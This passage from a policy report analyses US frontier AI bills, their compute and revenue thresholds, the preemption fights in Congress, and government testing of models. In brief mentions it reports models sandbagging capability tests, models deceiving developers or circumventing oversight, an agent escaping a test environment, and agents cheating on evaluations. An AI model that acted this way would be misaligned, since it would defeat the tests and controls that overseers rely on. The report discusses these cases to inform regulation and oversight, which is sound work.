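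Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate of g in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, an improvement of about 2.8 times a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the rate had risen to about four times a year.

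| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Share of the threshold | Cost at $2 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1/6 | $24 million |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1/27 | $5 million |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1/64 | $2 million |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1/216 | $650,000 |

The rows differ by a factor of almost 40, so no single row deserves much weight. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for dangerous skills may fall at a different rate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of the improvements help only in very large training runs. If so, small models have improved more slowly than the table implies. Techniques applied after training, by contrast, make progress faster than the table implies. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023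 that most of the ones they surveyed improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost.

DeepSeek's V3, the Chinese model trained on H800 chips, beat the original GPT-4 on standard tests, although its training took about a thirtieth of the threshold and about a sixth of the operations estimated for GPT-4. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations.

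Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who support compute thresholds, argued in 2024 that training compute is useful as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A company can calculate it before training begins, and the most capable models at any given time still tend to be among those trained with the most compute. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, replied the same year that the link between compute and risk is too loose and changes too fast to be a sound basis for policy.

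The disagreement is partly about where the danger lies. If it lies in a fixed level of capability, such as enough knowledge to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. The threshold could stay high or even rise if the danger lies in new abilities that nobody has had time to prepare for.

The FRONTIER Act seems to reflect both positions. It requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set the threshold to include models that present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in efficiency. But the bill allows the Under Secretary only to "increase" the threshold. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the power as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk". If smaller models become dangerous, the Under Secretary could not cover them without a new act of Congress.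 The June draft would have had the director of CAISI, as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called, recommend new definitions to Congress. That process would have been slower, but the director could have recommended a lower threshold.

### Triggers based on money, capability and use

Legislators could instead base coverage on a company's finances, on what a model can do, or on how people use it.

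| Trigger | When a company knows that the rule applies | How a company could avoid it | Why it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | Train a small model on a large one's answers, or use more computing when the model runs | Training becomes more efficient |
| Revenue or spending | After closing its accounts | Book the money in another company, or delay sales | Inflation and growth pull in more companies |
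| Capability | After testing | Test half-heartedly | Models outgrow the tests |
| Use | When it picks a market, or when customers do | Market the product as general-purpose | New uses appear |

Revenue is easy to audit but is a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory could spend billions of investors' dollars on a powerful model without selling anything. Capability is closest to what the law is meant to control, but someone has to choose the test. A company that wants to avoid the rule has little reason to look hard for dangerous skills, and some models have deliberately done badly on tests, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. A use trigger works well for hiring or lending, where the seller knows the purpose. It does little against a customer who hides that they want help with a weapon, and it can miss a model that a company uses only internally.

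Some lawyers would rather avoid technical triggers. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* rejects the common advice to "future-proof" the law and argues that lawmakers should make new technology fit the law instead. A duty to take reasonable care, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, fits that approach and needs no revision when training becomes cheaper. But companies may not learn what the duty requires until a judge decides, perhaps after a disaster.

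### Who the two federal texts cover

The June draft defined a "large" frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. It did not count a company with $50 million or less as a frontier developer, however powerful its model. A company that passed $500 million in January would not have had a large developer's duties until the following January.

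The FRONTIER Act drops the $500 million threshold. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, regardless of revenue. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Companies check these totals every month, which mostly solves the January problem.

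In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, argues that the spending test confines the bill to a handful of companies and spares smaller innovators. The change is sensible because spending is a better sign of ambition than sales. But a company must meet both the spending and sales tests to count as large, much as a chip had to meet both thresholds in the 2022 export rule. A developer that spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would avoid the large developer's duties, including the safety plan and the annual audit.

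The definition of an affiliate also has a gap unrelated to AI. Both texts define an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, so the subsidiary's revenue might not count. An Illinois General Assembly bill on frontier models avoids the problem with the words "directly or indirectly". A court might read the federal text as covering direct control too, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a word or two.

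### What counts as catastrophic

The June draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of damage to or loss of property worth more than $1 billion. The harm had to come from a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) calls this definition precise. The numbers are precise, but "foreseeable" and "material" are open to interpretation.

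The FRONTIER Act keeps the numbers and adds cyber weapons. Its opening words closely follow California's definition, as CounselStack reproduces it, and the Illinois bill begins the same way. At least part of the federal text's clarity therefore comes from work state legislators had already done.

One exclusion shows knowledge of the technology. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information already public in a substantially similar form, but the public source can't be another general-purpose AI model. Without that condition, a company could point to a rival's chatbot and claim that the information was already available. The exclusion is still hard to apply to a model that combines scattered scientific papers into a workable plan, because the plan might not be public even if every fact in it is.

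The bill also requires the harm to arise from "a single incident", a phrase that was not in the draft. If a model helped 100 criminals kill one person each in separate attacks, no single attack would exceed the bill's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries.

Both texts are vaguest on how much risk is acceptable. Under both, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. If a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the safeguards would be adequate. Nobody can measure the benefits or the expected damage with any confidence, and a developer could justify almost any risk by promising a large enough benefit. More knowledge of AI would help with the estimates, but Congress would still have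 to decide whether the public should bear a 1 per cent risk for those benefits.

### Safety plans, incidents and audits

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Large developers publish one and follow it | Same, with minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief |
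| Outside checks | A licensed body audits large developers twice a year | Large developers have a yearly compliance audit; a licensed body also assesses very large ones at least every six months |
| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | Same, but $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Expiry | Three years after enactment | None |

The safety plan must explain how the developer sets its risk thresholds, tests models against them, protects model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and responds to incidents. Neither text prescribes particular tests for dangerous capabilities, which is probably wise while the science is immature but leaves much to the agency and the auditors. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act takes a different approach. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would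 push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Act would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department programme for testing before release.

The two texts also differ on when duties begin. Both require a developer to publish a report on a new model by the day it deploys the model, meaning the day it makes the model available to outsiders. A company can therefore use a model internally for months before the public learns anything about it. The FRONTIER Act partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

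The June draft counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a reportable incident. Under that wording, a company might have had to report every time a user tricked a chatbot into answering a forbidden question. The FRONTIER Act instead covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model's deception undermines its developer's controls and materially increases the risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. Both texts make theft of model weights and "loss of control" reportable, but neither defines loss of control.

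An undefined term like that can delay a law for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to another federal framework, arguing that loss of control, self-improvement and weapons capability all lack agreed methods of evaluation. It cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

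Obernolte and Trahan improved the audit provisions between the June draft and the July bill. The draft required developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year, even if the government had not yet licensed any. The bill starts that year when the first licensed body has room for a client. The draft gave a company seven days to respond to an urgent warning and get the auditor's signed opinion on its response. The bill gives the company seven days to describe its fixes, the auditor seven more to judge them, and the company 21 days in all to report to the government.

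A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. That would be more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as very large, at about $1.7 billion, but a small expense for the biggest technology companies. The FRONTIER Act sets harsher penalties for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, and anyone who does so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

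The trigger for those orders is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk is a chance of harm, so any model that poses a catastrophic risk today arguably meets this definition, even if a disaster is years away. The sponsors probably meant that the harm itself must be close, but the definition does not require that.

The June draft's transparency duties would have lapsed three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the audit requirements would have too. Developers would have had a year to publish their plans, so the duty to follow them would have lasted about two years. The Commerce Department's power to write the transparency rules would also have expired after three years, but federal rules in the Government Accountability Office's 2009 study took four years on average to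 complete. An expiry date does force Congress to revisit an outdated law. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date and relies on the Under Secretary to keep the details current. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre and let it pay technical staff up to the vice president's salary, while the FRONTIER Act does neither.

### Containment and AI that helps build AI

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft, began pushing for language on model containment after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He also wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September.

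Containment means keeping a model inside an isolated computer system so it cannot reach the internet or other companies' machines. The July text does little to require this. Its safety plan must cover the security of model weights, but that mainly protects the model from thieves and would not necessarily stop an agent from breaking out of a test. The June draft came closer by requiring the plan to address risks from internal use, including a model "circumventing an oversight mechanism", but the FRONTIER Act leaves that item out of its list. The Under Secretary could restore it by rule, and the outside bodies that assess very large developers must still examine internal use.

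However, the bill would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face breach, because its exemption for tests covers only deception and not loss of control. OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach counted as loss of control, which the bill does not define.

By November, Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would require more incident reports and would override only weaker state laws. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

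AI self-improvement is hard to define in a statute. Programmers already use AI to write code, so a rule that covered any AI assistance would apply to almost every developer all the time. The share of code that AI writes would be easy to measure, but a rule based on it could miss important decisions, such as which experiments to run. Drafters could ask whether a person reviews each major training decision, but a company could meet that test by having someone approve hundreds of decisions a day without reading them. Whichever measure they choose, drafters will need to understand how AI companies do research, which the companies themselves know best.

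### Did Obernolte's training make the text clearer?

People who understand AI clearly wrote parts of the text. An emergency order would also cover compressed, retrained or merged copies of a model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. A drafter who did not know how developers copy a model's abilities would probably have left these out. The compute threshold counts later training as well as the original run, so a company cannot stay below it by splitting training into stages.

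The same bill contains basic drafting errors. The June draft accurately defined an AI model as a set of learned numbers that turn inputs into predictions. The FRONTIER Act instead takes its definition from a 2020 law, which as enacted defines artificial intelligence but not an AI model. Several provisions, including the one on raising the compute threshold, refer to lettered subsections of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered. The June draft had similar errors. It defined "foreign adversary" but gave the testing centre duties concerning a "foreign competitor", which it did not define. A discussion draft is bound to contain some mistakes, and a court would probably overlook the wrong letters. Still, a good legislative lawyer with no knowledge of AI could have caught all of these errors.

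Critics mostly raised objections that clearer definitions would not have resolved. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) relays a complaint from House Democrats' AI commission that the June draft did not match the scale of the problem. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it protected too little to justify displacing state laws. In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets. Both texts let developers impose security rules on auditors, which reduces that risk but does not remove it.

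It is also impossible to say how much of the text is Obernolte's own work. Trahan, their aides and the House's drafting lawyers presumably worked on it too, and state legislators had already written some of the definitions. Ted Lieu also has a computer science degree, and his Kill Switch Act has the testing exemption that might have excluded the Hugging Face breach. Comparing Obernolte's two texts at least keeps the technically trained sponsor the same. The July bill is better on incidents and audits but worse on the definition of a model and the risk of a model evading oversight.

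## Why has Congress not passed a law on frontier AI?

The FRONTIER Act has drafting errors, but they are not why it is still in committee. People often say the delay is due to members of Congress not understanding AI. It may also be that members disagree about state laws, committees protect their jurisdiction, the parties want different things, companies lobby against rules, or some members doubt that a law is needed. More training and more expert staff would help members understand AI but would do much less about the other obstacles.

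### From the Senate forums to the moratorium vote

Congress began by trying to learn about AI. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of nine private AI Insight Forums, at which senators heard from more than 150 executives, researchers and campaigners. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI and left committees to write any rules.

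The House had meanwhile set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu as co-chair. Its December 2024 report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The task force preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own sectors. It described preemption as a tool with advantages and drawbacks, and did not say whether Congress should use it.

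In 2025, Republican leaders tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill in May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it and then said that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no. More knowledge of AI would not have prevented her from missing a provision in a very long bill.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the campaign for the moratorium, agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to preserve her state's legal protections for children and musicians. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators were less united than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. The vote is also weak evidence of how many senators would support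 a federal safety law, because the moratorium would have blocked state rules without creating federal ones.

Supporters of preemption tried again later that year to pass it through the annual defence bill, but failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

### The December 2025 order and the drafts of 2026

President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered "onerous". The order could not displace any state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court ruling, but it gave states a financial reason to hesitate. Colorado's attorney general threatened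 to sue, and by June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Members of Congress offered their own plans in 2026. On 18 March Senator Blackburn released a draft of nearly 300 pages that would make AI developers liable for foreseeable harm and repeal Section 230 after two years. Its supporters presented it as a single federal rulebook, but according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would let states pass more protective laws and would probably leave many existing state laws in force. On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

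The Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, included a three-year preemption clause that covered only state rules on how companies develop models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the clause would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another California law on watermarking.

Two technology trade groups supported the draft. Unions and safety groups opposed it, mostly because it would override some state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, argued that states had protected the public for two decades while Congress stalled (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, replied that fifty different state laws could make the country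 fall behind China.

Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". This counts against the view that ignorance is what has stopped Congress from passing a law, because Obernolte and Lieu both have technical degrees and had run the task force together, yet they could not agree on a starting point.

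### Eight committees and eleven bills

As a single bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it, so the sponsors divided it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject.

Accounts differ on which bills the House Science Committee approved and when. Saxena first reports that 11 bills cleared the committee in July, but later in the same article says that only those assigned to it did. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a vote on 25 June and lists ten bills on AI and data centres. It treats them as separate from the draft, although at least two cover the same subjects. The committee's *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (2026) shows that members considered three bills on 21 July, the first of them on earthquakes. The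 most likely explanation is that the whole package had 11 bills and that the committee approved its share, along with some related bills, in June.

The ten bills that Roll Call describes deal with research, education, voluntary guidelines and the Commerce Department's testing centre, and none would impose safety duties on frontier developers. Most passed unanimously, partly because members postponed their disagreements. Obernolte called one bill's $20 million a year for the testing centre "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said she dropped an amendment on the effects of data centres after Republicans threatened to withdraw the bill it would have amended.

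By mid-September, no part of the package had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a recombined package in December. But Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's agreement, and by early December Congress still had not agreed on a text.

Other AI bills have stalled even without a dispute over state law. Obernolte and Lieu, the two best-known technical members of the House, are sponsor and cosponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which went to the Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025. Eighteen months later, according to Broadband Breakfast, the committee had not held a markup, the meeting at which members amend and vote on a bill.

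House leaders can overcome divided jurisdiction when they want to. In June 2002 they created a temporary select committee to assemble the bill establishing the Department of Homeland Security. It collected other committees' recommendations, and the House passed the bill about five weeks after creating the committee. But in 2019 House Democrats created a select committee on climate change that could investigate and make recommendations but not write legislation.

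Democrats have not decided whether to create a new committee for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee, which some incoming chairs oppose. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for party leader to Schumer, who has not taken a position, according to Lau and colleagues. A new committee would do little about the division between existing committees unless it could send its own bills to the floor.

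### Two privacy bills and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The history of federal privacy legislation helps separate these explanations, because members of Congress had years to study the subject. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2. It would have limited the data companies could collect, overridden most state privacy laws, and eventually let people sue.

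Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak. Nancy Pelosi of California, then Speaker of the House, said it did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had. The full House never voted on the bill.

In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, proposed a second bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. It again combined preemption with a right to sue. House Republican leaders disliked it, and civil rights groups turned against it after the sponsors removed its protections against discrimination. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the committee's vote in June, just before the meeting was due to begin.

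The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed much more easily. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May.

| | 2022 privacy bill | 2024 privacy bill | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) |
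|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on state law | Displaced most state privacy laws | Displaced most state privacy laws | No general preemption |
| New right for individuals to sue | Yes, after a delay | Yes | No |
| Companies affected | Most of the economy | Most of the economy | Mainly websites that host users' content |
| Position of key leaders | Speaker and Senate committee chair objected | House Republican leaders objected | President, First Lady and both parties' leaders supported it |
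| Result | Cleared committee only | Committee vote cancelled | Became law |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act neither required states to give up their own laws nor exposed companies to new private lawsuits. It addressed a harm with identifiable victims, such as Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her. Several large technology companies supported the bill. Its easy passage does not prove that Congress drafted it well, since digital rights groups warned that people would use false complaints to remove lawful material.

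A fake nude picture is far easier to understand than a frontier model, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act alone cannot show whether it passed because members understood the issue or because it did not preempt state law. The 2022 privacy bill is more informative because members understood it well enough for 53 of 55 committee members to support it, yet it still failed over state law and enforcement. However, these are only three bills, and they differ in many ways.

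A related bill, the DEFIANCE Act, shows that one chamber can act quickly on a visible harm without a law resulting. In January 2026 users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were generating as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour, by one estimate. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Senate quickly and unanimously passed the bill, which would let victims of such images sue. The Senate had also passed a version in 2024, but the House let it lapse.

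### Party conflict, lobbying and honest doubt

Party conflict explains less of Congress's record before 2027 than it seems to. When the moratorium failed, Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. They did not need Democratic votes because they had attached it to a budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. It failed because Blackburn and other Republicans objected to it. Party priorities do help explain why no safety law advanced in 2025 and 2026, since Republican leaders set the agenda and focused on supporting innovation.

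Lobbying has a mixed record too. Technology companies have pressed hard for federal preemption of state AI laws, and Leading the Future, an industry-backed group that spends on elections, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. But the companies lost the moratorium vote. In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. Congress has still not overridden the states, which suggests that money alone is not enough to get the industry the law it wants.

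Companies may find it easier to stop a bill than to pass one, because they need to persuade only one committee chair or party leader. This would be consistent with the absence of a safety law, but it is hard to prove because a chair who ignores a bill seldom has to explain why. Campaigners clearly think the chairs matter. After the November election, more than 50 groups urged Democratic leaders to deny chairmanships to industry allies and to members who accept money from technology political action committees (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*).

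Some objections to regulation deserve an answer regardless of how much companies spend. Some opponents fear that Congress would impose costs before anyone knows which safeguards work, or that conflicting state laws would slow useful products. The tech trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preempting such laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. More than nine-tenths of the estimated saving therefore depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises output.

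Some members of both parties also have doubts about frontier AI laws. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that it focused on hypothetical dangers and relied on tests that did not yet exist. The Hugging Face breach has since made some of those dangers less hypothetical, but it did not show which tests a law should require. Lofgren will probably chair the House Science Committee in January, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will join her in the House.

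Members' ignorance of AI therefore seems to be a contributing cause rather than the main one. Those who know little about it are more likely to defer to companies, as Speaker Johnson proposed, or to wait for more study, as the Senate did in 2023. But the members who know most have disagreed about state law, and even bills they agree on have waited for a hearing.

### Why preemption is so hard to settle

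Disagreement over preemption is the explanation that best fits the record. It helped defeat the 2022 privacy bill, was the whole subject of the moratorium fight, and now divides the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. The disagreement is partly about how strict the federal rules should be. In December 2025 Lieu said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". People who expect a weak federal law want states to keep their powers, and they might object less to preemption if the federal law were strict.

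Sponsors have usually proposed that companies accept federal duties in exchange for states no longer adding their own. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that waiting makes such a trade harder to agree on. Each new state law gives that state's members of Congress something to defend, as Pelosi defended California's in 2022.

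House members are now trying to legislate without that trade. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act, which sets a floor that states may exceed. The same day, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". Lieu is drafting a third bill that would also set a floor.

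A federal floor removes the main objection from states and safety groups. Support from Maloy, who wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, shows that some Republicans like it too. But a floor gives companies less reason to cooperate, because they would have to follow federal rules and still keep track of fifty state legislatures. The sponsors have not published the full text of any of the three bills, so members have yet to argue over the details.

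### The November 2026 election

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* gives the figure as 65 per cent among Democrats and 39 per cent among Republicans. The poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so its figures include people who worried mainly about their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centres. They clearly wanted some kind of action, but the poll is weak evidence of support for any particular rule on frontier models.

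The new Democratic majority can bring bills to the House floor without Republican help. In the Senate, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate, even if every Democrat agreed. If all members voted, overriding a Trump veto would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats could align their bills with the framework the White House published in March. The framework covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, so a bill limited to those topics could pass without addressing catastrophic risk.

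Committee chairs will also affect whether Congress passes a law. Cantwell will probably chair the Senate Commerce Committee again, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). She helped stop one privacy bill and wrote the next, and she has published an AI framework that would require companies to report serious incidents promptly.

The new Congress should make it easier to judge which explanations are right. If a bill that sets a federal floor passes both chambers and Trump vetoes it, preemption will no longer look like the main obstacle. If the bills remain in committee under Democratic chairs, industry influence or rivalry over jurisdiction will look more important. Long disputes among Democrats over thresholds, tests and the meaning of "loss of control" would suggest that lack of knowledge, or honest doubt, matters more than the record so far implies.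 A House vote alone would be weaker evidence, because members can safely support a strict bill if they expect the Senate or the president to stop it.

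## Can federal agencies test and supervise frontier models?

A small office in the Commerce Department already tests frontier models while Congress debates what to require of their developers. The office was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The office can test a model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot delay a release or order a change, so it does not supervise developers the way the FAA supervises aircraft makers.

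### What supervision takes

An agency that wants to know whether a new model could break into a power company's network needs access to the model before release, while the developer can still fix problems easily. It also needs a version without safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A refusal does not show whether the model could have carried out the attack, and users often find ways around safeguards.

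Someone then has to build the test. A cyber test may need a simulated network with realistic weaknesses, and a biology test needs questions that only a few specialists can write. Test designers also write "scaffolding", software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a long task. If the scaffolding is poor, a model may fail at a task that a skilled attacker could get it to do.

Interpreting the results takes skill too. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an AI agent had booked the right flight and could miss a serious mistake along the way. CAISI's researchers have also found that some agents cheat on tests. Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did, which can run to hundreds of pages.

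Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers gave a Chinese model ten attempts at a simulated attack, each limited to 100 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost at most $5,000. An agency must run many such tests on many models, but the total is still far below the cost of training a frontier model. Secure facilities are harder to obtain. Agencies need them because specialists who test for weapons risks may need classified information, and because a model without safeguards would be valuable to a thief.

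Finally, someone has to act on what the testers find, for example by requiring better safeguards or warning power grid operators.

### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the office as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and rarely enforces rules. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their models in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

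In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the renamed center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Its mission moved towards national security and foreign competition, but it kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

The center's current mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That duty is in tension with testing the same companies' products. The FAA had a similar duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it, until Congress removed the duty to promote it in 1996.

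CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), so it now had agreements with five large developers. NIST (2026) described the usual terms in a March presentation. CAISI gets access to models before and after release, the companies waive their terms of service so that CAISI staff can try to break the safeguards, and CAISI shares the results with the companies in confidence. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none.

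These are good terms for a tester, but companies accept them voluntarily, and the public knows little about them. The Commerce Department removed its announcement of the May agreements within a week and gave no explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Two people familiar with CAISI later said its testing was continuing, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported.

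CAISI relies on other agencies for some of the specialists and facilities it lacks. It chairs a taskforce on national security testing whose members include the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that tests under the May agreements would take place in classified environments. But CAISI's official mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, and the June executive order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) a new classified process for testing cyber skills.

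### What the published tests measured

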